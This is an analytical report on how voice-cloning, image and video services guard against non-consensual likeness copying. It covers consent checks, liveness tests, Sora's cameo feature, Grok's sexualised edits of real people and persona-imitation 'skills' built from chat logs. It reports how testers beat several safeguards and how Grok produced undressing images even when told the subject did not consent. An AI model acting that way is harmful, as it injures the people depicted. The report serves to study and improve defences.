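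Removing the names would not make the register harmless. Kato replaced the actors' identifiers with codes before releasing any data, but points out that this does not anonymise the embeddings, which are themselves biometric. Whoever held a national register of voices could use it to identify an anonymous caller, a protester in a video or a journalist's source. People who changed their minds might also find it difficult to leave. NIST notes that some fast search systems store their registers in structures where it may not be simple to delete one person.

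The law in some places rules out building a register like this without asking the people in it. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using biometric data to identify individuals unless an exception applies, most obviously the person's explicit consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to notify people in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and allows people to sue companies that don't. Checking an uploaded sample against the register raises a similar problem, because it makes an embedding of whoever is in the sample, including people who never joined the register.

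The remaining option is a register that people choose to join. It would be much smaller and would suit someone who already has a reason to worry, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to fake recordings of her. If one American in a thousand joined, it would list about 340,000 people. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would still block about 29% of innocent uploads, so even a voluntary register needs better accuracy than that, and voice systems are far less accurate. The operator would also have to check the identity of everyone who joined, or people could register somebody else's voice to stop that person from using it.

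As with the removal methods, the larger weakness is that people would have to sign up before anyone targeted them. They would give up some privacy in advance and be protected only on services that check the register.

A compulsory register would include the many honest customers who want to clone their own voice, so each of them would match their own entry. The service could let them through only by confirming that the customer and the person on the list are the same. Once it can do that, it no longer needs the other entries, because it can compare the uploaded sample with the customer directly.

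## Consent checks before a voice is cloned

A service can require proof that the speaker agrees to the clone, instead of trying to recognise everyone. Software compares the sample that the customer wants to clone with a new recording of the speaker reading a sentence aloud. This takes one comparison, however many people the service has to protect. At a false match rate of 0.45%, the check lets through only about one impostor in 220. Nobody has to register in advance, so it would have covered Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal, even though he had no dealings with the cloning website.

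The service still has to process biometric data. In the Turkish speech system Alania-2, Saygili and colleagues compute speaker embeddings in memory, never store them, and ask the speaker for separate consent to the comparison.

### From the sentence to the record

A consent check starts with a sentence that the speaker is very unlikely to have said before, so that an old recording can't pass. Alania-2 draws its sentences from about three million combinations, and each sentence expires after 15 minutes. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, proposes a "voice consent gate" in which a language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. In the first, the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model that will do it. The second is about an everyday topic such as the weather and is meant to supply a wider range of speech sounds.

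Reading a random sentence aloud shows that the speaker was present, but not that they knew why they were reading it. Someone could ask a friend to read out a line about the weather as a favour. With Hugging Face's wording, the friend would have to say aloud that they agree to have their voice cloned. Neither design can detect whether a partner or employer pressured the speaker.

Next, speech recognition software transcribes the reading and compares it with the sentence. The software then checks that the voice matches the one in the sample. Hugging Face's demonstration skips the voice check because it uses the reading as the sample, so the clone has the voice of whoever read the sentence. Cloning from longer or older recordings still requires the check.

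Recordings and good clones also pass the match, so a service needs a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a person is speaking at that moment. The simplest version accepts audio only from a microphone, as Hugging Face recommends. This is weak on its own because a microphone also picks up sound from a loudspeaker. Software can look for the traces that loudspeakers and speech generators leave in audio, and a short time limit gives an impostor less time to prepare.

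Finally, the service keeps a record, whose value depends on what the service knows about the account. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, writes that four of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test described below required only a name and an email address to open an account. If a forged reading gets through under a false name, the record still proves the forgery but may not identify the forger.

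### Six products, and what changed

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of voice-cloning products. It concludes that four of the six, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that their customers could upload audio of someone else speaking, from a YouTube video for example, and only had to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had permission.

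Descript and Resemble AI did more, but the testers got past both companies' checks without the speaker's involvement. Descript had customers record a consent statement, and the testers passed with a synthetic voice. Resemble AI required customers to record in real time, and the testers passed with an existing recording. According to IT Brew (2025), the investigators did not find the Resemble AI clone compelling.

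Resemble AI already used speaker matching at the time. Zohaib Ahmed (2024), its chief executive, had told the US Senate that customers must provide a consent clip in the voice they want to clone, and that the company blocks them if the voices differ. This check could not have stopped the testers, because a recording of the person being cloned would match that person's voice.

Speechify has since made the largest change. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, addressed a complaint about the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by UCLA law students, Speechify's voice-cloning page displayed a script for customers to read but never checked that they had read it. The testers cloned the voices of a public figure and a private individual, and no safeguard stopped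 them.

On 23 September Speechify stopped accepting unverified consent on its programming interface, which other companies use to build its voices into their own products. Those companies had previously vouched for the speaker by sending a name and an email address. Under the new process, described in the company's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, Speechify issues a single-use phrase that expires quickly, transcribes the speaker's reading of it, checks that the voice matches the sample and keeps the recording. Speechify announced the change on 13 August, giving developers less than its usual twelve months' notice because, it said, cloning without checking the speaker's agreement is "a safety liability".

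The new process has three gaps. Clones that customers made under the old rules still work. The faults that the federation found in Speechify's own apps may remain, because the September change applies to the programming interface. Speechify receives the reading as a file from another company's software, so it cannot be sure that anyone spoke into a microphone. The migration guide lists refusals for the wrong words, the wrong voice and unusable audio, but none for a replayed or synthetic reading.

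Descript now lets customers upload a consent statement instead of recording one in the app. ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* describes a check for the company's "professional" clones, in which the customer submits a recording of the user. Lovo has gone bankrupt, Ahmed reported in *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), his company's weekly review of deepfake news.

Rules at other companies differ just as widely.

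| Service | What the speaker reads | How the reading arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Alania-2, fine-tuned clones | A random sentence, valid for 15 minutes | Live, in the browser |
| Alania-2, instant clones | Nothing; the customer states that the speaker agrees | None |
| Speechify, programming interface | A single-use phrase | As a file from the customer's software |
| OpenAI, custom voices from recordings | A published phrase, the same for every speaker | As an uploaded file |
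| Microsoft, personal voice | A published statement with the speaker's and company's names | Uploaded, or recorded on the site |
| Descript | A consent statement in English | Uploaded, or recorded in the app |

A forger can look up the phrase that OpenAI uses and prepare a fake reading in advance, so OpenAI's check gives weaker protection against forgery than Speechify's. OpenAI relies more on limiting who can clone voices. Only eligible organisations that go through its sales team can clone a voice from a recording, and each can create at most 20 such voices.

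Microsoft also publishes its statement, but the speaker has to fill in their own name and that of the company that will use the voice, so a genuine statement to one company is no use to another. This matters to people who record for a living. Two voice actors sued Lovo, alleging that it had turned recordings from one-off jobs into voice models and sold them without their knowledge.

### The price of a threshold

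Alania-2's speaker match wrongly rejects about 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of readings by someone else. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, and 1,000 of them come from people trying to clone someone who has not agreed. If all 1,000 read the sentence in their own voice, the check makes these mistakes:

- honest customers turned away: 99,000 × 0.005 = 495
- impostors let through: 1,000 × 0.0045 = 4.5

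If a higher threshold halved the share of impostors who pass and doubled the share of honest customers who fail, the service would refuse another 495 honest customers to stop two more impostors. That is a poor trade-off for most businesses, though the people whose voices those two impostors would clone might prefer the higher threshold.

Letting people try again does less harm. If each attempt were independent, only two or three of the 99,000 honest customers would fail twice. But an impostor with ten attempts would get through 4.4% of the time instead of 0.45%, so the service has to cap the attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the service compares the same voice with the same sample each time, so retries help both groups less than this.

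The estimate of 495 could be far too low, because it rests on 84 genuine pairs, apparently with no failures. If the true failure rate were 3.5%, 84 independent trials would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. At that rate the service would turn away about 3,500 honest customers. The 84 pairs also came from only 13 speakers, which makes the estimate even less reliable.

The figure of 4.5 depends on the impostors using their own voices. Alania-2's instant clones have an average similarity of 0.651, well above the threshold of 0.45. If 100 of the 1,000 impostors submitted synthetic readings that good, nearly all of them would pass the match, and the total would rise to about 104. Adjusting the threshold would then make little difference, and the result would depend on the liveness check.

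### When a synthetic voice gives consent

To forge a consent reading, an offender already needs a clone of the person's voice, but any cloning service without a check can supply one. Hugging Face acknowledges this weakness in its consent gate and suggests adding speaker matching and metadata that shows the audio came from a live recording.

In their own service, Saygili and colleagues stop Alania-2's programming interface from synthesising a consent sentence while it is waiting for someone to read it. Other companies don't know which sentences are pending. Their services could block standard consent statements such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's, which are easy to recognise, but random sentences, which are the hardest to prepare for, look like any other text. Someone running an open-weight model on a home computer could synthesise either kind.

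Supporters reply that the checks make unauthorized cloning harder. An impostor has to find a second tool, make a convincing clone with it and have the clone read the sentence before it expires. A check would have added steps for Dazhon Darien, who cloned Eiswert's voice. It might have stopped him, or he might have moved to a website without one.

The weakness in this reply is that someone whose first clone can fool the check may not need a second one. The check then matters mainly when the service behind it makes better clones than the unprotected tool. For example, Alania-2's fine-tuned clones are clearly closer to the speaker than its instant ones, so a check on fine-tuning can keep an offender from turning a passable copy into a close one. But the instant clones, which are easier to make, have no live check. Saygili and colleagues write that only the customer's statement guards against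 misuse there, and they plan to add live verification.

If a service clones a voice only from the speaker's recorded consent statement, forging that statement is less useful, because the final clone inherits the flaws of the forged recording. Consumer Reports got a poor clone from Resemble AI, which is consistent with this. The benefit will shrink as cloning tools without consent checks improve.

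Detectors of synthetic speech could strengthen these checks. Resemble AI sells one, and Ahmed reports that it flagged a clone of the late British announcer Phil Sayer with high confidence, although the file had no watermark, the hidden signal that some services add to their output. This is only one clip, and the report comes from the detector's maker. Still, a cloning service can use a detector under better conditions than a social platform can. It can require a clean recording in a format it chooses, and after a false alarm an honest customer only has to record again, whereas a platform might delete a genuine post.

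### People who cannot read the sentence

A strict check excludes some of the people whom voice cloning helps most. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may want a clone of their old voice but can't record a new reading in it. People who can still speak but whose speech has changed may also fail the check, either because the software can't transcribe them or because they no longer match their old recordings. Those who get an early diagnosis can record the reading while they are still able to, but others need an exception.

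ElevenLabs offers manual verification, in which customers send documents and an explanation instead of a reading, according to developer documentation republished by Tessl. The company also runs a programme that aims to give voices to a million people with permanent speech loss, and patients and clinicians can apply directly, according to a summary by Plushcap. Descript's upload option is partly for people who cannot record in its app.

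Impostors can also exploit exceptions by submitting forged documents. A reviewer can ask for a clinician's confirmation, though, which few people will go to the trouble of forging. Such reviews are too slow and expensive for every customer but practical for a small group with a specific need.

Live checks would protect dead people well if every service required them, because a dead person can never pass one. Phil Sayer, who recorded the London Underground's "mind the gap" announcement, died in 2016. In 2026 his widow, Elinor Hamilton, learned that someone had uploaded his voice to a cloning platform, Fish Audio, by ticking a box. Ahmed, citing a report by the British radio station LBC, writes that users had generated speech from the clone more than a thousand times. The platform asked Hamilton for her husband's death certificate before it would remove the clone. She did not want to give a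 private document to strangers, and in late June the clone was still available.

The platform required far more evidence from the widow than from the person who uploaded the voice. A platform needs some proof before it grants a removal request, or anyone could have other people's voices taken down. But it could suspend the clone while it checks, and ask the uploader for the proof of consent it never requested. Ahmed sells a competing service, so he has a commercial interest in the story, but the same imbalance would result from any rule that accepts a ticked box at upload and then requires documents for removal.

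Hamilton wrote on the website of her voice-over business, Sayer Hamilton, that there are ethical ways to clone a voice and that "I cloned my dead husband". The family had authorised a clone through a licensed platform a couple of years earlier so that the rail network could keep his announcements up to date, and his estate kept the rights. A rule that only a living speaker can consent would have blocked the family's clone as well as the stranger's. A service that wants to allow clones like the family's needs a procedure for estates, in which the person asking must prove that the speaker has died and who inherits before the service makes any clone.

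### Law for the makers of voice tools

No US federal statute specifically requires a consent check, so the complaint against Speechify relies on general consumer law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The condition that the injury is not reasonably avoidable fits private individuals especially well, because the person in an uploaded recording, unlike a customer who can read the company's terms and go elsewhere, may never have heard of the company.

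The federation argues that Speechify's script was deceptive because the company presented it as a real safeguard when it was not one. Used alone, the deception argument would give companies a reason to drop weak checks instead of improving them, which is why the unfairness argument matters. Consumer Reports also suggests that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer law. Grace Gedye, who wrote its report, told Claburn that open-source tools complicate matters but that pushing American companies to do better is still worthwhile. Both groups are advocates, and neither cites a ruling against a voice-cloning company on these grounds.

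Companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Customers supply the sample and the script, but the federation argues that Speechify is at least partly responsible for the content because it generates the audio itself.

The federation also accuses Speechify of breaking Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives every individual a right in their own voice. The act applies to companies as well as their users, because it covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. Most cloning services would reply that their primary purpose is lawful narration and dubbing.

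The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give every American a right over digital copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms that knowingly host unauthorised copies would be liable for up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but it stalled after an objection on 30 September, according to the software company Fora Soft. Some state or national rules may already be changing what companies offer. Speechify now refuses cloning requests from certain jurisdictions, but it judges location by the server that sends the request, which may be in a different country from the person making the clone.

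Nobody in Britain has a general right to their own voice. *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trade marks and passing off, which is a claim against someone who trades on another's reputation. Passing off requires a reputation in the voice, so CMS expects it to help only very famous people. In August 2026, more than 80 performers asked the prime minister in an open letter to make the voice a protected right, and the government has promised a consultation. For now, a private individual's best argument is probably data protection law, since a recording of an identifiable person is personal data even if the voice has no commercial value.

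## Checks on photos and video in hosted image generators

Image and video services rely mainly on filters and on records of what each account has done. They can apply the filters to the written request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture. A voice-cloning service can reasonably ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud, because many of its customers want a copy of their own voice. A similar check would be impractical for photos, because people edit pictures of their children, their friends and whole wedding parties, and would need a recorded statement from everyone shown.

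### What the operator can learn at each step

A filter on the written prompt blocks a request before the model generates anything. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the company's video generator, describes software that scans each prompt and blocks those that break OpenAI's policies. Sora also blocked text-only requests for videos of public figures. This block matters little to private individuals, because the model cannot draw them by name anyway.

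The wording of a request often shows what the customer wants, but it is poor evidence of consent because customers rarely say whether they have permission.

Software can estimate whether an uploaded photo shows a realistic person, whether that person looks like a child and how much they are wearing. It cannot distinguish a photo the subject provided from one the customer copied from a colleague's profile. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it restricted uploads of all video and of photos that showed a realistic person. This was a strong protection for private individuals, since the model had nothing to copy their likeness from. It also prevented people from animating pictures of their grandparents.

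OpenAI relaxed the restriction within six months. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. Like the consent checkbox on voice-cloning sites, this attestation gives the company grounds to act against a customer who lied, but no way to tell who is lying. OpenAI compensated by restricting videos made from such photos more strictly than other videos.

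Checking the finished image before the customer receives it can catch harmful content that came from an innocent-looking prompt. OpenAI scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and used a separate model trained on its content policies to judge the result. Checking the output adds no information about consent, since an image of an undressed woman looks the same whether or not she agreed to it. But if the customer uploaded a photo, the operator can compare it with the output and detect that the person has been undressed.

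OpenAI tested this last check with thousands of prompts from people it had asked to break the system. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that refused nothing, graded the videos, and checked which ones the filters would have blocked. For nudity and sexual content involving a real person's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of the bad videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. For the same kind of content without a real person's likeness, they blocked 96.0% and wrongly blocked 3.8%. The filters probably block a smaller share of harmless videos for ordinary customers, because the testers were looking for borderline cases.

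Even with a miss rate of 1.6%, a customer who keeps trying may get a bad video through. If every attempt were independent, 43 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and the prompt filter would stop some of them earlier, so 43 is only an illustration. The operator should count refusals because repeated attempts raise the chance of a miss.

Account history can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as one face uploaded twenty times, or the same instruction applied to photos of thirty different women. These patterns don't prove what the women agreed to, but they are good evidence of what the customer is doing. OpenAI says it combined automated detection with human review to find such patterns, and gave users a chance to respond when it penalised them. A company can also sue a user. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok,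 filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

Checks that rely on an account's history are weak against new accounts, which have none. Someone targeting one person may need only one picture, and would have it before any pattern appears.

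### Consent rules and content rules

An operator can use these checks to enforce consent rules and content rules. Under a consent rule, the service refuses a request unless the person in the picture has agreed. Under a content rule, it refuses to make certain changes, such as removing clothes, to any realistic image of a person, regardless of who it is.

A content rule protects private individuals because it protects everyone, so nobody has to enrol before someone targets them. Unlike a blocklist's, its error rate does not grow with the number of people protected. OpenAI's filter for sexual content wrongly refused 2.4% of harmless test videos, and covering more people would not change that figure.

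The two rules disagree about many ordinary requests. The table assumes that each works as intended.

| What the customer asks for | Consent rule | Content rule against undressing |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague, undressed | Refuses | Refuses |
| A colleague, fully clothed, stealing from a till | Refuses | Allows |
| A birthday video of a grandmother who doesn't know about it | Refuses | Allows |
| The customer's own body, undressed | Allows | Refuses |
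| A friend who agreed to appear in videos, now shouting abuse | Allows | Allows |

The second row is the serious gap. Many images can ruin someone without nudity: a teacher asleep at her desk with a bottle, a married man kissing a neighbour, a Muslim woman without her headscarf. Operators can forbid more kinds of content, and most do. OpenAI's filter for extremism and hate blocked 96.8% of the violating test videos, so it might well have caught a video version of the fake recording of Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal. But a fake video of him calmly admitting to taking money from the school would have contained no forbidden content.

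OpenAI concedes that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. A victim's family would immediately know whether a scene is false or would humiliate the victim in front of a particular audience, but the operator has almost no way to find out.

A content rule also blocks adults who want such images of themselves, for example to preview the result of surgery. A service can allow these requests by checking consent, as a voice service does. Only a small share of requests then need the check, so it is much easier to run than a consent check on every family photo.

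### Sora's likeness feature

The best-known consent rule for video was in OpenAI's Sora, whose "cameo" feature let users record a short video of their own face so that the app could put them into generated scenes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), users could keep the cameo to themselves, share it with friends or open it to everyone on the app. They could revoke access at any time. They could also see and delete any video containing their cameo, including other people's drafts.

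Besides offering cameos, OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not made one. To block videos of famous people, it had to recognise their names and faces. For everyone else, the block depended largely on the restriction on uploads, because a private person's likeness could enter the system only as a photo, a video or a cameo.

The remaining opportunity for impersonation was the recording step, which included a check that a live person was in front of the camera. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that Reality Defender, a company that specialises in identifying deepfakes, got past this step within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with every person they tried. The company's chief executive, Ben Colman, said that "any smart 10th grader"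 could work out which tools to use. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system and that it was continually strengthening Sora.

Colman's firm stands to gain from the result, and the article doesn't say how many people the researchers impersonated. Still, a perfect success rate within a day is a bad result for a check meant to keep impostors out. It is hard to say whether private individuals were safer than the executives. Most have less usable footage online, but a former partner may have hours of it on a phone, and a company is less likely to notice a user impersonating a private individual than one impersonating a celebrity.

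The feature also had a problem that no identity check could fix. *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* reports that users who had willingly shared their likeness found videos of themselves shouting racial slurs, or found that fetish accounts had used their likeness. They had agreed to appear in other people's videos, but probably not in videos like these. OpenAI later added a content rule to its consent rule by offering a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

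OpenAI published its new rules for photos of family and friends on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it was closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to the computing power the app consumed when every leading AI company was short of it. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the complaints about deepfakes and a crackdown on videos of public figures. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the programming interface. Cost was probably a large part of the decision, so the closure is weak evidence of whether the consent feature could have worked. OpenAI never published how often impostors got through or how many people complained about videos of themselves.

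### Grok and the undressing of strangers

Neither rule was working when xAI released Grok's image tools. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a Virginia lawsuit, which says xAI made image generation and editing available to all its users in December 2025. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that from late December, people sent huge numbers of photos of real women and children to Grok's account on the social platform X and asked it to undress them, dress them in swimwear or give them sexual poses. Grok posted the results in public.

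The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days to estimate how many were sexualised. According to The Decoder, the centre, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. It classed 101 as sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000.

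The sample is large enough that the sampling error on the three million estimate is only about 1%. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images and ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The way the centre classified the images adds more uncertainty than sampling does. According to Particle News, the centre did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, so some of the images may show invented people or users who edited themselves. The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the posts. Even at the lower figure, Grok produced more sexualised images than human moderators could have reviewed one by one.

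On 8 or 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On 14 January, according to Holyrood, it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The first change gave X a payment record for each customer, which helps with tracing, though a subscription did not deter the man who cloned Eiswert's voice. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this change merely made the abuse profitable. The second change restricted content, but only for Grok on X. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

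Nine reporters then tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photos of fully clothed colleagues and friends, and in many cases told Grok that the person did not consent. According to TechStory, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, the reporters had described the person as vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

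These customers volunteered the one fact an operator normally cannot learn, and Grok went ahead anyway. Virginia's lawsuit offers a partial explanation. The instructions xAI had published for Grok told it to "assume good intent" and set few limits on sexual content. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

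Reuters sent similar requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. dev.ua adds that they cited safety policies and a ban on making intimate content without consent. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the episode that hosted services can stop the crudest abuse, but it is limited because the reporters asked plainly and, unlike a determined abuser, made no great effort to get round a refusal. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) recounts that a June 2026 Wired investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, five months after the promised restrictions, as well as openly circulating guides to getting round those restrictions.

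The companies' stated rules now differ less than their behaviour did in January. OpenAI forbids using another person's likeness without permission, but enforces this mostly with content filters. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refuse sexualised edits of real people, at least when asked directly. xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it does not allow explicit images of real people made without their consent in Grok, and that it closes accounts and notifies the police. None of the four companies verifies that the person in an ordinary uploaded photo has consented to its use.

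Governments reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and could fine it up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Penalties have been slower. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under that law assessed Grok.

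On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the renamed xAI under their consumer protection laws. The Consumer Federation of America wants regulators to use the same kind of law against Speechify. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation. It argues that the companies misled the public in January about their new safeguards, and that users could still make the images through the Grok app and website.

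### What the law now requires

Until recently, most law in this area applied to the person who made or shared an image. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) places a duty on the companies that offer the tools. It amends the AI Act to ban any system that generates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, including a cloned voice in a fake sexual recording.

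A provider breaks the rule if its system exists to make such material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report. The second condition covers a general-purpose service like Grok, which is not sold as an undressing tool.

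The safeguards listed in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A regulator could therefore use other companies' refusals as a benchmark, since a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't decline a request its rivals all decline. Services that intend to produce intimate images must instead have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

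The ban does not cover all the images in the scandal that prompted much of the attention. Its preamble defines intimate parts and excludes realistic pictures of a partly nude person in which those parts are covered. The ban would therefore usually not cover a stranger's photo edited to show her in an ordinary bikini, which thousands of Grok's users requested. It also does not cover clothed scenes that are merely false or cruel. Criminal law has to deal with most individual abusers, because the AI Act does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes among the "deployers" it regulates.

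The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. National market surveillance authorities are its main enforcers, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). According to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), researchers found nine of the ten largest undressing sites still online that afternoon. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission is still taking comments on its draft guidelines. But these sites have no reputation to protect and may be run from anywhere, so they are much harder to police than a company like OpenAI. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading through their services.

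The United States has concentrated on removing images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it illegal to publish intimate images of minors, or of adults who have not consented, and requires platforms to take them down within 48 hours of a request. Ostrovsky dates enforcement of the removal duty from May 2026. Britain now has a 48-hour limit too, but EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament.

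A removal duty does not stop anyone from generating the image, and it starts only when the victim finds the picture and reports it. For a private individual that may be late, since nobody monitors the internet for a school secretary and her colleagues may see the picture days before she does. Forty-eight hours is also a long time when a picture is circulating in a school or an office. Shultz and colleagues criticize the European rules on similar grounds, and add that most of the material is on small, often offshore sites where the strictest duties don't apply.

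## Imitating someone's writing and personality with a language model

The new bans on fake intimate images don't cover a chatbot that answers messages the way a former girlfriend used to, because it produces only text. Building one requires no training and little skill. In spring 2026, an open-source project called colleague-skill reduced the work to a short routine, and others soon adapted it to imitate former partners, bosses and wives.

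### From an archive to a file

The project now called Distilly began as a way to keep what a departing employee knew. Its technical report, *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lists the material a user can supply: Slack and WeChat messages, email archives, PDFs, screenshots or pasted text. According to the current documentation, *colleague-skill* (Distilly, 2026), users of the workplace app Lark only have to enter a colleague's name, and the software collects the messages itself once its bot is in the relevant group chats.

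A language model then analyses the material using two sets of prompts. One extracts how the person works, such as their procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and the other extracts how they talk and behave. *CounterPersona* (2026), which proposes a defence against this kind of copying, includes a similar prompt. The prompt instructs the model to record the target's wording, tone, habits of questioning, reactions to particular situations and contradictions, using only the target's own messages as evidence.

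The software writes the results into plain text files that anyone can read and edit. For a colleague, the behaviour file has six layers. The contents below are for an invented engineer, loosely based on the project's demonstration.

| Layer | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Hard rules | Never accepts blame before checking the dates |
| Identity | Mid-level engineer at a large app company |
| Expression | Short sentences; asks for context before answering |
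| Decisions | Rejects anything that breaks the house format |
| Relations with others | Curt with newcomers, careful with managers |
| Corrections | Would ask for the log here, not apologise |

The package is a "skill", a folder of instructions that an AI agent can load. Agents are programs, such as Claude Code or Codex, in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. At first the agent reads only the skill's name and a short description. When the user calls on the skill, the agent adds the full instructions to the model's input, and the model writes its reply accordingly. If a reply sounds wrong, the user can type something like "he would not say that", and the software records the situation, the wrong reply and the right one. Users can also run the work half or the behaviour half alone.

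Unlike messages pasted into an ordinary chatbot, a skill is a file that the user can improve, send to someone else and load into any of the eight agents that Distilly supports.

*Ex-Partner.skill* uses the same design to imitate a former partner. The user supplies chat logs, social media screenshots and photos, and the times and locations embedded in the photos help build a timeline. The result combines a record of shared memories, including inside jokes and patterns of arguing, with a five-layer description of the person. In a sample exchange, the user writes that they miss their ex, and the bot tells them to get some sleep. A repackaged version, ara.so's *Trending-skills ex-skill-distill* (2026), says that late-night chats and records of fights are the most useful material, ahead of everyday messages, and that one paragraph of description is enough to produce a working persona.

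ForkLog (2026) reported that colleague-skill had more than 8,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by early April 2026. Zhou and colleagues counted about 18,500 on 28 May, and the project passed 20,000 on 13 August. Its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors in May. Stars are a poor guide to how many people use a skill. Claude Marketplaces' *Create Ex* (2026), a directory entry for the former-partner skill, shows 6,600 stars but only 193 installations through one popular installer. People can also install it by copying the files, so the total number of installations is unknown.

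### How good the imitations are

The project's developers don't claim that a skill reproduces the person, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it does. Results from other researchers' tests of related systems depend heavily on whether they measured opinions, writing style or conversation.

The best-known result on imitating opinions comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024), which simulated more than 1,000 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a language model and compared its survey answers with the person's own. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. So if someone gave the same answer to 80 of 100 questions both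 times, their simulation would match about 68. Simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same scale.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported weaker results. Its simulations drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but across 19 studies they did only marginally better than generic AI personas. The average correlation between people's responses and those of their simulations was 0.20, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?*. Even matching someone's survey answers falls far short of passing for them in a chat.

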